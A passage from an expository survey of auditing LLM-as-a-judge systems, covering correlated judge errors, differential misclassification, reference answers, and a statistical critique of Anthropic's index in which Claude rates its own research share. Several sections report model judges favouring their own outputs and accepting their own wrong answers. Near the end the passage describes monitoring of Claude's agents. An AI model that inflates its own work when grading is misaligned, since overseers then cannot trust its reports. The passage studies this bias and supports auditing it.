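An auditor could also try to model the dependence between judges. In one test, Kohli gave less weight to judges whose errors were strongly correlated with others'. Compared with a majority vote, this raised accuracy by 0.4 points on MNLI, 0.7 on SNLI and 1.4 on RewardBench, but lowered it by 2.5 points on AlphaNLI, even though Kohli used true labels to set the weights. Dawid and Skene's method, which assumes that judges' errors are independent, lowered accuracy by 1.3 points on MNLI and raised it by 0.8 on AlphaNLI.

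Kohli concludes that no weighting scheme can get a third independent opinion out of about 2.2 effective votes. But the effective-vote formula describes only the average of the votes, and an auditor can also learn from which judges agree and how strongly. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, use a model that physicists developed to describe magnets. Let $J_j$ be 1 if judge $j$ votes yes and 0 if it votes no. For an item with true label $y$, the probability of a set of votes is proportional to

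$$\exp\Big(\sum_j h_j^{(y)}J_j+\sum_{j<k}W_{jk}^{(y)}J_jJ_k\Big).$$

The number $h_j^{(y)}$ controls how readily judge $j$ votes yes on items with true label $y$. The coupling $W_{jk}^{(y)}$ is positive if judges $j$ and $k$ tend to vote yes together on these items, and negative if a yes from one makes a yes from the other less likely. If all the couplings are zero, the judges err independently.

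If the couplings are the same for both true labels, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights adjusted for the dependence between judges. If the couplings differ, the best rule must also use pairs of votes, because which judges agree with each other is evidence about the true label.

### Why a majority can keep failing

Suppose half of a set of posts are harmful, and a very large panel of judges votes on each one. About 30% of the judges flag each harmless post. On a harmful post, the judges tend to vote the same way. 90% of them flag it in 80% of cases, but only 10% do in the other 20%, perhaps because the harmful meaning is indirect.

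Each judge does better than chance, flagging 74% of harmful posts and 30% of harmless ones. But the majority misses every harmful post that only 10% of the judges flag, so it is wrong on 10% of all posts. A million judges would produce the same error rate, because adding judges only gives a more precise estimate of how many misread each post.

An auditor who knows the pattern can identify these posts. About 30% of the judges flag a harmless post, so a post that only 10% flag must be harmful. With enough judges, this rule is almost never wrong. Yet by Kohli's definition, a panel like this could never have more than about 3.9 effective votes, so a low number of effective votes doesn't always limit what an auditor can learn from a panel.

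Balasubramanian and colleagues prove this for a family of Ising models with the same structure. As the number of judges grows, the error rate of the best rule falls to zero, but that of a rule that assumes independence stays above a fixed level, even if the rule uses each judge's correct error rate.

The proof depends on shared mistakes leaving a recognizable pattern in the votes. If 30% of the judges had flagged the misread posts, the same share that flagged harmless ones, no rule could have told the two apart. The demographic-bias scores in Rwanda look more like this case, because the AI judges gave nearly the same perfect score whether or not the clinicians saw a problem.

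Dependence between judges can also matter in small panels. In a constructed example with three judges, the first and third usually vote together and the second usually votes differently. For one combination of votes, a method that assumes independence gives "yes" a 97% probability, when the correct probability is 4%. But that combination occurs on only about 1 in 400 items. Over all eight combinations, ignoring the dependence lowers accuracy from about 86% to 84%.

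### What it takes to learn the dependence

Like Dawid and Skene's method, the Ising method alternates between estimating the true labels and re-estimating how the judges behave. It needs votes from all the judges on many items, but no true labels. The full model also needs at least five judges to have as many free counts as unknowns. Three judges can vote in eight ways, which gives seven free counts for 13 unknowns. Five judges give 31 of each, and six give 63 counts for 43 unknowns. As with Hui and Walter's method, having enough counts doesn't guarantee a unique solution.

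Balasubramanian and colleagues tested the method with six judges on three tasks. The judges decided whether a passage answered a question, whether a comment was toxic, and whether a summary of a news article was correct. The researchers fitted the models to votes on 2,500, 3,000 and 1,000 items respectively. The table shows accuracy against the true labels.

| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote, assuming independence | Ising model, same couplings for both labels | Ising model, separate couplings |
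|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Relevance | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
| Toxicity | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
| Summaries | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

These gains are much larger than those from Kohli's correlation-based weights. Some of the difference may come from the tasks, and some from the Ising model's ability to use pairs of votes. But Balasubramanian and colleagues also tuned any settings of the methods by hand for the best performance, which an auditor without true labels couldn't do in the same way. The table leaves out the best single judge, which beat the whole panel in three of Kohli's four tests. Their theorems describe the best possible rule when the couplings are known, but don't guarantee that the fitting procedure will find those couplings.

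A deeper problem is that, like the ranking methods in the last section, this method may detect a preference the judges share, such as one for long answers, instead of the true labels. Zhao, Shin and colleagues try to separate true quality from such confounders in *From many voices to one*, and name identifiability as one of the main technical challenges. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest checking the fitted model on a small set of items with true labels.

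Once an auditor has some true labels, even weak judges can be useful. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, found that when a labelled calibration set is used to produce well-calibrated probabilities, using the whole panel can work better than keeping only its most accurate members. To estimate an error rate, the auditor can use the panel's combined verdict as the judge's grade in prediction-powered inference. This method tolerates shared errors, and Balasubramanian and colleagues say it is compatible with their models.

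## Language models auditing another model's labels

Some audits use no human labels, only another language model as the reference. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, ran such an audit for a study of how prompts affect what models make up. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Llama 4 Maverick, answered 180 questions about cities, films and scientists that don't exist. Some follow-up prompts only asked the model to reconsider, while others pressured it, for example by insisting that an invented film was real. The study compared how often each prompt led to an unsupported claim, meaning a specific statement about the invented thing.

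An automatic pipeline labelled the responses, using fixed rules for the clear ones and DeepSeek V4 Pro as a judge for the ambiguous ones. Two models from other companies served as reference raters, Mistral Large 3 as the primary and MiniMax M3 as the secondary. Both followed a written rubric and saw neither the pipeline's labels nor the study's hypotheses. Crayton stresses that neither rater provides ground truth.

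The first audit covered 288 responses, 48 for each of six prompts. The primary rater labelled all of them. The secondary rater labelled 96 and agreed with the primary rater on 94. The second audit covered 300 model-question pairs, each with the model's responses to the same four prompts. Both raters labelled all 1,200 responses and disagreed on 57 (4.75%).

In the first audit, the pipeline matched the primary rater on 266 of the 288 responses (92.4%). Its $F_1$ score, which combines sensitivity with precision (the share of flagged responses that contain a claim), was 0.916. The pipeline's $F_1$ was 0.669 on a separate sample of 550 responses that Crayton had filled with difficult cases, but a score from such a sample doesn't apply to the whole study.

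### How accurate labels can create a false difference

The study's result is a difference between prompts, and a high overall accuracy doesn't guarantee that the difference is right. Take two prompts, A and B, that both lead to unsupported claims in 30% of responses. The labeller catches 90% of the claims under both prompts, but wrongly flags 5% of the other responses under A and 15% under B. The shares of responses that it flags are then

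$$\begin{aligned}
\text{A: }&0.30\times90\%+0.70\times5\%=30.5\%,\\
\text{B: }&0.30\times90\%+0.70\times15\%=37.5\%.
\end{aligned}$$

The labels show a 7-point difference between the two groups when there is none, even though they are right on 93.5% of the responses under A and 86.5% under B, which is 90% overall if the groups are the same size. A labeller that wrongly flagged 10% of the responses under each prompt would also be 90% accurate, but it would flag 34% of each group and show no difference.

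In general, let $p_j$ be the true rate under prompt $j$, and let $s_j$ and $a_j$ be the labeller's sensitivity and false-positive rate there. False positives raise the measured rate and missed claims lower it, so the net error is

$$b_j=a_j(1-p_j)-(1-s_j)\,p_j.$$

The measured difference between B and A is off by $b_B-b_A$, which is $7.5-0.5=7$ points in the example. Even if the labels are 90% accurate under each prompt, the difference could be off by as much as 20 points if all the errors under one prompt were false positives and all the errors under the other were missed claims. Crayton notes that epidemiologists have studied this problem, which they call differential misclassification, since the 1950s.

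The pipeline's false-positive rate in the first audit, measured against the primary rater's labels, ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across the six prompts. These rates are very uncertain. The 33.3% is 7 of 21 responses, and a statistical test did not rule out equal rates under all six prompts. Crayton estimates that detecting a 10-percentage-point difference between two prompts would require about 292 responses without unsupported claims for each prompt, and the audit had between 20 and 38.

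### How the conclusions about the prompts changed

The second audit compares the rate of unsupported claims between prompts. It measures each difference twice on the same responses, once with the pipeline's labels and once with a rater's, so it needs no separate estimate of each error rate. The neutral prompt asked the model to reconsider. The "certainty-only" prompt expressed confidence in the model's knowledge. The "confidence" prompt also insisted that the thing existed and asked for an answer without hedging. The "assume-existence" prompt told the model to assume that the thing existed and answer directly. The table gives the differences in percentage points.

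| Comparison | Pipeline | Primary rater (95% interval) | Secondary rater |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Certainty-only minus neutral | +9.3 | +2.3 (−3.2 to +7.8) | +2.3 |
| Confidence minus neutral | +11.3 | +7.0 (+2.1 to +11.8) | +10.7 |
| Confidence minus assume-existence | −16.3 | −16.7 (−22.3 to −11.1) | −19.0 |

The pipeline's labels indicated that merely expressing certainty made the models more likely to invent things. The primary rater's labels do not support that conclusion, because the interval for the difference includes zero. The pipeline overstated the difference by 7.0 points relative to the primary rater (interval 1.3 to 12.8) and by the same amount relative to the secondary rater.

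The confidence prompt still increased unsupported claims according to both raters. The pipeline overstated this effect by 4.3 points relative to the primary rater, but by only 0.6 points relative to the secondary rater, so it isn't clear whether the pipeline made much of an error.

The last comparison hardly changed, but it is the least surprising, since one of its prompts told the models to assume that the invented thing was real. A claim made under that instruction may only show that the model followed it, which is why Crayton sets aside a similar comparison from the first audit. Better labels can't fix this problem, because the prompts ask for different things.

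Crayton also tried correcting the pipeline's rates with the Rogan-Gladen formula, using separate error rates for each prompt from the first audit. This reduced the difference between the confidence and neutral prompts from 11.3 points to 3.2, but the interval around the corrected difference ran from −14.6 to +19.7. Forty-eight calibration responses per prompt were far too few for a useful correction.

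### What the reference has to get right

The formula for $b_j$ applies to the raters too. A rater measures a difference correctly if its net error is the same under both prompts, even if that error is large. A rater that overstates both rates by 5 points still gives the right difference.

If only the direction of the difference matters, a rater is good enough if it does better than chance and has the same sensitivity $s$ and false-positive rate $a$ under both prompts. As with the two tuberculosis tests, the measured difference is $s-a$ times the true one. With $s=90\%$ and $a=10\%$, for example, true rates of 50% and 30% would appear as 50% and 34%, so the difference would shrink from 20 points to 16 but keep its sign.

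Agreement between two raters doesn't show that either condition holds. If both wrongly flag the same responses under one prompt, they will agree and produce the same false difference. Since models from different companies often make the same mistakes, the identical results for the certainty-only prompt are only modest evidence that 2.3 points is right. Also, none of the 96 responses that both raters labelled in the first audit came from the prompt with the pipeline's highest false-positive rate.

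A rater's errors may vary between prompts. A prompt that asks for answers without hedging changes how the answers are worded, and a rater may more easily mistake a guess for a claim when it is firmly worded. The line between a guess and a claim can be unclear even with a written rubric. When Claude Sonnet 5 relabelled the 288 responses, it flagged three speculative answers that the primary rater had not counted as unsupported claims. All three were given under the same prompt.

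An auditor who can't measure the reference's errors can still report how large they would have to be to change the conclusion. If the reference is wrong on at most a share $\epsilon$ of the responses under each prompt, its net error for each prompt is at most $\epsilon$ in either direction, so the true difference between two prompts lies within $2\epsilon$ of the measured one. Crayton calculates this range for an error of 5 points. The table also shows a wider range that allows for sampling error by starting from the ends of the primary rater's confidence intervals.

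| Comparison | Range for a 5-point error | With sampling error | Error that could erase the difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Certainty-only minus neutral | −7.7 to +12.3 | −13.2 to +17.8 | 1.2 points |
| Confidence minus neutral | −3.0 to +17.0 | −7.9 to +21.8 | 3.5 points |
| Confidence minus assume-existence | −26.7 to −6.7 | −32.3 to −1.1 | 8.3 points |

Only the last comparison keeps its direction. Each figure in the last column is half the measured difference, because errors of that size in opposite directions under the two prompts would account for the whole difference. These figures ignore sampling error. With sampling error included, an error of about 1 point would be enough to put the effect of the confidence prompt in doubt.

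The 5 points are an example. They are close to the 4.75% of responses on which the raters disagreed, but if the raters share errors, both could be wrong much more often than that.

An auditor who knows something about the reference's errors can narrow the range. If they are all false positives, for instance, the difference can be off by at most $\epsilon$ instead of $2\epsilon$. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes a judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate in the estimation, and has a version in which the judge's performance can vary between kinds of output.

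### Questions the judge can't answer itself

Crayton's raters had an easier job than most judges, who usually have to work out whether an answer is right, often without knowing the correct answer. Everything in Crayton's questions was invented, so any specific claim about it was unsupported, and a rater only had to recognize whether a response made such a claim.

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters in *No Free Labels*. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with full reference answers, and the researchers added 40 math and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and experts labelled each of the 1,200 answers three times as correct or incorrect. The researchers left out the 14% of answers on which the experts reached no clear verdict. Five of the six models then graded the answers.

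The experts had also graded the judges' own answers, so the researchers could separate the questions each judge answered correctly from those it got wrong. The table shows each judge's kappa with the experts, where 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Judge | Answered correctly: no reference answer | Answered correctly: human-written | Answered wrongly: no reference answer | Answered wrongly: judge's own | Answered wrongly: human-written |
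|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

Without a reference answer, the judges did little better than chance on the questions they had got wrong. Writing their own reference answer didn't reliably help. A human-written reference answer raised kappa to between 0.56 and 0.81 on the same questions, so the judges hadn't failed only because those answers were hard to grade. Even Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, agreed with the experts more often when it had human-written answers than GPT-4o did without them.

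The experts saw the same reference answers as the judge when they graded, so part of the improvement may come from both relying on those answers, including any mistakes in them. This probably explains only a little of such a large effect.

A model can write the reference answer, but a person has to check it. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges' average kappa was 0.69 with human-written answers, 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers that people had verified, 0.46 with no reference answer, and 0.21 with human-written answers that people had edited to make them wrong. Unchecked answers are risky, since 15 of the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 wrote for the MT-Bench questions were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

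The judges were also more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was their own than if it came from another model. The gap was particularly large when the judge had no reference answer or used one it had written itself, and a human-written reference reduced it. This is another case of unequal errors between groups, here the models being compared, so a judge that is also being ranked will tend to place itself too high.

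### When grades alone can rank models

Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Judging LLMs*, worked out when AI judges' grades are enough to rank models correctly without true labels, given unlimited answers to grade. For pass-or-fail grades, one judge is enough if it does better than chance and has the same sensitivity and false-positive rate for every model. The judge's acceptance rate then rises with a model's accuracy, so ranking the models by acceptance rate gives the right order, although their actual accuracies remain unknown.

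The assumption that a judge treats all models alike is hard to meet. It failed in Fiedler's experiment, where the judges' raw verdicts ranked the less accurate model above the more accurate one.

Vossler and colleagues also allow for judges that favour themselves. If each judge has the same error rates for all models except itself, the order is still identifiable with at least two judges and four models. Suppose models X and Y judge each other and two further models, C and D. X accepts 50% of C's answers, 70% of D's and 60% of Y's, while Y accepts 60% of C's, 70% of D's and 68% of X's. The gap between C and D is 20 points for X and 10 points for Y, so each point on Y's scale equals two on X's. Y's 68% for X therefore corresponds to 66% on X's scale, and the order is D, X, Y, C. The calculation doesn't use either judge's grades for its own answers. C and D must differ in accuracy, because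 otherwise the auditor can't convert one scale to the other.

With three or more grades, the order is not identifiable in general, even if a judge treats every model alike. The next table shows an example with two models graded from 1 (worst) to 3 (best).

| | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Model C, judge's grades | 30% | 40% | 30% | 2.00 |
| Model D, judge's grades | 15% | 65% | 20% | 2.05 |
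| Model C, true grades if the judge is strict | 30% | 10% | 60% | 2.30 |
| Model D, true grades if the judge is strict | 15% | 45% | 40% | 2.25 |

If the judge is always right, D is better. But a strict judge might give a 3 to only half of the answers that deserve one, and a 2 to the other half. Then the true share of 3s is twice the share in the judge's grades, and C is better because it has more of them. Both explanations fit the judge's grades exactly, and having the judge grade more answers wouldn't show which is true.

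Vossler and colleagues prove that adding judges doesn't solve this problem either. Their proof uses only how often each judge gives each grade to each model. It leaves out which graders agree on which items, which the methods from earlier sections use.

The result supports the common advice to ask AI judges for pass-or-fail verdicts instead of finer grades. But a "fail" category can include both near misses and nonsense, and a judge will probably accept near misses more often. If one model's failures are mostly near misses, the judge's false-positive rate is higher for that model, and the condition for a correct pass-or-fail ranking no longer holds.

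Judges can also compare two replies instead of grading each one. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* gives each judge a parameter for how sharply it distinguishes better replies from worse ones, and estimates these parameters together with the quality of the models. Less reliable judges then have less influence on the ranking. But this single parameter doesn't describe a judge's preference for its own replies. If the assumptions about the judges are wrong, more data can increase confidence in a wrong ranking.

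Vossler and colleagues propose a Bayesian method for cases where the conditions may not hold. It starts from a prior distribution over the judges' error rates, much as Dendukuri and Joseph did for medical tests, and combines it with the grades to estimate how plausible each ranking is. Ordinary confidence intervals allow only for sampling error, while this method also allows for uncertainty about the judges. In the three-grade example, a prior that strongly favours the judge being accurate would favour D. A prior that allows a wider range of error rates would leave both orders plausible even after millions of answers.

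The auditor then repeats the analysis with stronger and weaker priors to see whether the ranking changes. On five benchmarks with known true labels, the method's intervals contained the true ranks substantially more often than existing methods' intervals did. The prior hardly affected the rankings on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, or SummEval, a set of news article summaries. On Omni-MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the ranking changed with how much trust in the judges the auditor built into the prior.

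## Claude rating Claude's share of Anthropic's research

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index uses Claude, the company's own model, to estimate how much of the company's AI research Claude does. Anthropic introduced the index as a prototype on 17 September 2026, in *Measuring the pace of AI development*. The rater is less independent here than in the prompt study, where the raters came from different companies than the judge they were checking.

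The index uses six automation levels from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks progress in AI. They run from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works without a human). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI at AL3 can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

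Claude produced the ratings in three steps. One Claude agent turned a sample of staff members' working weeks into about 15,000 tasks in 542 groups, using internal records such as Slack messages. A second agent assessed each group, and a Claude judge then assigned it a level. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

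Sampling error is a minor concern. If the 542 groups were a random sample with equal weights, the 26% figure would have a 95% margin of error of about 3.7 points. The grouping could matter more, because each group gets a single level but contains about 28 tasks on average. If Claude led 40% of the tasks in every group, the judge might reasonably put every group at AL3, and the index would be 0% instead of 40%.

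### What the staff ratings add

Anthropic also asked staff to rate their own areas of work, and these ratings serve as the reference for auditing the Claude judge. Staff did not see Claude's evidence, so a misread record that misled the judge would not also mislead them. The judge and the staff gave the same level 59% of the time and were within one level of each other 97% of the time. Pairs of staff members gave the same level only 35% of the time.

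The 97% figure only weakly supports the headline. AL3 and AL4 are one level apart, so a judge could confuse them every time and still be within one level of the right answer. A judge that gave AL3 to everything would be within one level of any rating from AL2 to AL4.

The other two figures suggest that Claude agrees with staff more than staff agree with each other. One explanation is that Claude's ratings are close to a consensus around which individual staff members vary. Suppose half the staff choose the consensus level for a group, a quarter choose the level above and a quarter choose the level below. A judge who chooses the consensus level then matches a random staff member 50% of the time, while two random staff members match each other only $0.5^2+2\times0.25^2$, or 37.5%, of the time.

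This explains the direction of the difference, but not its full size. Let $p_k$ be the share of possible staff raters who would give a group level $k$. Two of them, picked at random and rating separately, match with probability

$$\sum_k p_k^2.$$

On average, 59% of staff ratings are at Claude's level and 38% are one level away. The chance that two random staff ratings of the same group match is the sum of the squares of the shares at each level. This sum is smallest when the 38% split evenly between the level above and the level below and the percentages are the same for every group, which gives $0.59^2+2\times0.19^2$, or about 42%. This minimum doesn't depend on whether Claude is close to the consensus. So if the pairs had been chosen at random from the same staff and had rated the same groups, they should have matched at least 42% of the time.

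With fewer than about 190 independent pairs, the gap between 35% and 42% could be chance. It would not be statistically significant at the 5% level, even if the 59% and the 97% were exact. If the gap isn't chance, the pairs aren't comparable with the ratings behind the 59%. For example, two people may be more likely to share an area when it is large or varied, and each may then have a different part of it in mind.

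Pairs of staff raters agreed less often than they would have by picking levels at random in the proportions Claude's ratings gave. With 26% at AL4 and at least 64% at AL3, random picks would match at least 48% of the time. Either staff spread their ratings more widely than Claude did, or the areas with two raters were unusual. If staff did spread their ratings more widely, the share of work they put at AL4 could be quite different from 26%.

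### How large the "leads" share could be

The agreement rates by themselves hardly limit that share. Suppose each group has equal weight, the published percentages apply to the groups that staff rated, and the staff ratings are always right. Let $u$ be the share of groups that staff put at AL4 or above and Claude put lower, and let $w$ be the share for which the opposite is true. The correct "leads" share is then

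$$L=26\%+u-w.$$

Claude and staff gave different levels to 41% of the groups, so $u+w$ can't exceed 41%. If staff put every group that Claude rated AL4 at a lower level, $w$ is 26%, $u$ could be zero, and $L$ would then be 0%. If every disagreement was a group that staff moved up to AL4, $L$ is 67%. The 97% hardly lowers this upper limit. Claude put at least 64% of the groups at AL3, so one-level disagreements alone could add 38 points and bring $L$ to 64%.

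Anthropic could narrow this range by publishing which side gave the higher rating. The table shows how much that would help, using invented figures for the disagreements.

| What the auditor knows about the 41% that differ | Possible "leads" share |
|---|---:|
| Nothing more | 0% to 67% |
| Staff were lower on 30% of all groups and higher on 11% | 0% to 37% |
| Staff were lower on 11% of all groups and higher on 30% | 15% to 56% |
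| Only Claude chose "leads" on 12% of all groups, and only staff did on 8% | 22% |

The last row gives a single number because it counts exactly the disagreements that affect the headline. A full table of Claude's levels against staff levels would provide those counts and show whether Claude and staff simply draw the line between AL3 and AL4 in different places.

The rise since February looks more secure at first. If Claude's ratings in February put less than 1% of the work at AL4, they can't have wrongly put more than about 1% of the other work there. Assume the judge had the same error rates in August and does better than chance. By the formula for a judge's acceptance rate, the true share in August is then at least

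$$\frac{0.26-0.01}{1-0.01}\approx25\%.$$

But the error rates probably did change. If most work in February was far below AL4, the judge had few chances to mistake AL3 for AL4. By August, much more of the work may have been close to that threshold. A judge that is too generous in borderline cases could have been nearly always right in February and often wrong in August while reading the records by the same rule. Some of the measured increase could come from the additional errors.

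### Staff who disagree with each other

All of this treats staff as correct, but if every group has one correct level, at least one person is wrong whenever two staff members give a group different levels. If staff pairs differ 65% of the time, the average staff member is therefore wrong at least 32.5% of the time. Using 32.5% as the reference's error rate, the limits from the first section put the Claude judge's error rate between 8.5% and 73.5%.

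Staff can also share a bias. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, criticized Anthropic's use of an earlier staff survey in a risk report. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. It also cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Choosing a level for one's own area may be easier than answering that survey's questions, but people who use Claude every day could still all overestimate or all underestimate its role.

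Some groups may have no single correct level. For example, a researcher might give Claude a high-level prompt, let it write all the code, then step in several times to change the direction. One reader of the definitions could call this supervision and choose AL4, while another could call it close direction and choose AL3.

Guerdan and colleagues (2025) study this problem in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Auditors usually validate a judge by asking each person to choose one rating per item, combining those choices into a single correct answer, and giving the judge credit for matching it. But the forced choices hide which other ratings people would have accepted. Suppose ten people all consider both AL3 and AL4 reasonable for a group, and seven choose AL3 when they must pick one. A judge that chooses AL4 is then wrong by majority vote, even though all ten people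 would have accepted its answer.

The remedy is to ask people for every rating they consider reasonable, called a response set, and to compare the judge with those sets. Guerdan and colleagues tested this with nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. The judge that agreed best with forced choices sometimes performed about 30% worse than the judge chosen with response sets.

For the index, response sets would separate disagreement about the facts from disagreement about the scale. If staff accepted only AL4 for 15% of the work, and either AL3 or AL4 for another 20%, Anthropic could report that Claude leads between 15% and 35% of the work, depending on how the definition is read. More raters would make both percentages more precise but wouldn't reduce the range to a single number.

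### The alternative annotator test

If human labellers disagree, an auditor can instead test whether a model could replace one of them. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a procedure for this. The procedure needs at least three people who have labelled a shared set of items.

The auditor leaves out one person at a time and compares that person and the model with the people who remain. For exact labels, each one's score on an item is the share of the remaining people who gave the same label. Let $\rho^f_j$ be the share of items on which the model scores at least as well as person $j$, and let $\rho^h_j$ be the share on which person $j$ scores at least as well as the model. Ties count for both. The model beats person $j$ if a statistical test supports

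$$\rho^f_j>\rho^h_j-\epsilon.$$

The margin $\epsilon$ allows the model to do somewhat worse than the person because its labels are cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for expert annotators. Suppose an expert scores at least as well as the model on 85% of items. With enough items, the model can pass against that expert if its true rate of scoring at least as well as the expert is 70%. The auditor repeats the test for each person, corrects for running several tests, and accepts the model if it passes against at least half of the people.

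A model that passes is about as close to the group as a typical member is, within the margin. It may still be wrong whenever the group is wrong, and sharing the group's errors makes it easier to pass. In Calderon and colleagues' experiments, models passed on some tasks and not on others, so passing on one kind of labelling doesn't show that a model would pass on another.

Passing doesn't guarantee that the model gets the overall share right either. Suppose three staff members rate every group independently, and each gives AL3 half the time, AL2 a quarter of the time and AL4 a quarter of the time. A judge that always gives AL3 scores at least as well as the person left out on about 91% of groups, while the person scores at least as well as the judge on 75%. Given enough groups, the judge would pass even with no margin. But it would report that Claude leads none of the work, while staff choose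 "leads" 25% of the time.

The 59% and 35% from the staff comparison would suggest that Claude passes the test easily if they described the same groups. To run the test properly, Anthropic would need to find at least three people who know the same research areas well. That may be hard, because in many areas only one or two people know how much steering Claude needed.

### Asking the same model again

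Claude can rate every group as often as Anthropic likes. Repeating the ratings is useful for measuring how consistent the model is, but it doesn't measure bias. If a model's rating is the true value plus a constant bias plus random noise, the bias cancels when the auditor subtracts one run from another, so a model that always rates its own role one level too high will look perfectly consistent.

Suppose a judge gives yes-or-no verdicts. It is always right on 75% of items and always wrong on 15%. On the remaining 10% its answer varies, and it is right 70% of the time. Its error rate is $15+3=18\%$, but two runs disagree on only 4.2% of all items. A majority vote over many runs would correct nearly all the errors on the items where its answer varies, lowering the error rate to about 15%. More runs couldn't lower it further, because the judge gets the other 15% wrong every time. The five-run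 vote in the MedCalc-Bench audit also couldn't correct errors that were repeated in every run.

As with pairs of staff, half the disagreement rate between runs is a lower limit on the error rate. In this example the limit is 2.1%, far below the actual error rate of 18%. A high disagreement rate is therefore a good reason to reject a judge, but a low one is not a good reason to accept it.

A second prompt can expose a few more mistakes, because some depend on wording. If Claude's ratings changed a lot when Anthropic described the levels in a different order, the headline result would depend heavily on how the prompt was written. But a mistake that appears under both prompts stays hidden, and a model from another company may make it too, just as the nine judges on the panel shared mistakes.

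### Models that favour their own output

A model grading its own work may favor text it recognizes as its own. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 could tell their own summaries from those of other models and people more often than chance. When the researchers trained models to recognize their own text better, the models' preference for it also grew.

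A model may prefer its own answers because they are better, so the preference alone doesn't show bias. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separated justified preference from bias by using questions in mathematics, factual knowledge and coding that have checkable answers. Much of the preference in capable models was justified, but judges also preferred their own answers in some cases where those answers were worse. Stronger models made fewer mistakes, but when they did make one, they were more likely to prefer their own answer. Having judges reason at length before giving a verdict reduced this bias. In Krumdick and colleagues' finance experiment, judges also accepted their own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers.

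An auditor can't tell from these experiments which way the index errs, because the Claude judge was rating how much of a task Claude did and how closely people directed it, not choosing the better of two answers. It might give Claude too much credit, for example because agents leave long written records while a researcher's decisions may leave only a few lines. It might also give Claude too little, if staff discussed the work at length and Claude did most of it without writing much about it. The evidence on self-preference is a reason to check for bias, but it doesn't provide a correction to apply to the 26%.

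Anthropic has tried to check for judge bias in a different comparison. It selected moments from real work sessions when a researcher had sent the work in an unhelpful direction. It showed Claude models only what came before each moment and had them propose a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the human's step or the model's was better.

To check the judge, Anthropic repeated the comparison at 127 moments when the human's next step was already strong. A judge that always preferred Claude's suggestion would prefer it there too, so this control can expose a large bias. A small bias is harder to detect, because a judge that slightly favours Claude could still choose the human's step when it is clearly better, and let its bias decide only the close cases. The index would benefit from a similar control, using tasks that several people agree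 were led by humans and others that they agree were led by Claude.

### Bringing in outside evaluators

Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic says the challenges include the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of standard methods. The three steps of the index make shared errors more likely to go uncorrected. If the first agent overlooks a researcher's contribution because it took place in a conversation, the second agent and the judge have no better record to work from.

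Anthropic also plans to embed evaluators from several outside organizations and give them access to systems and data comparable to employees' access, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. These evaluators could draw a random sample of groups, study the original records and assign levels before seeing Claude's. If they accepted the levels they agreed on as trusted labels, they could combine them with Claude's ratings using prediction-powered inference, which remains valid even if the judge is biased.

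They could also examine the monitoring of Claude's agents, which Anthropic reported together with the index. According to Mint, an automatic monitor checked more than a billion agent decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of the highest-priority cases. As with the disputed medical labels, they would need to check a random sample of unflagged transcripts to estimate how much the system missed.

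Outside access doesn't guarantee that the public can check the result. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up research at the company. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the main result was that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. This doesn't confirm the 26%, because it measures how fast research moves rather than how much of it Claude leads.

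METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would help others speed up. He also said the review was separate from the plan for embedded evaluators. Readers outside the company still have to trust the reviewers' judgment, which is better than trusting Anthropic alone but weaker than seeing the evidence.

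### Finding wrong labels in a model trained on them

Some papers on self-audits explain more clearly when their methods work. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses a classifier to look for mistakes in the labels it learned from. The method needs no trusted labels, although the paper uses some to test it.

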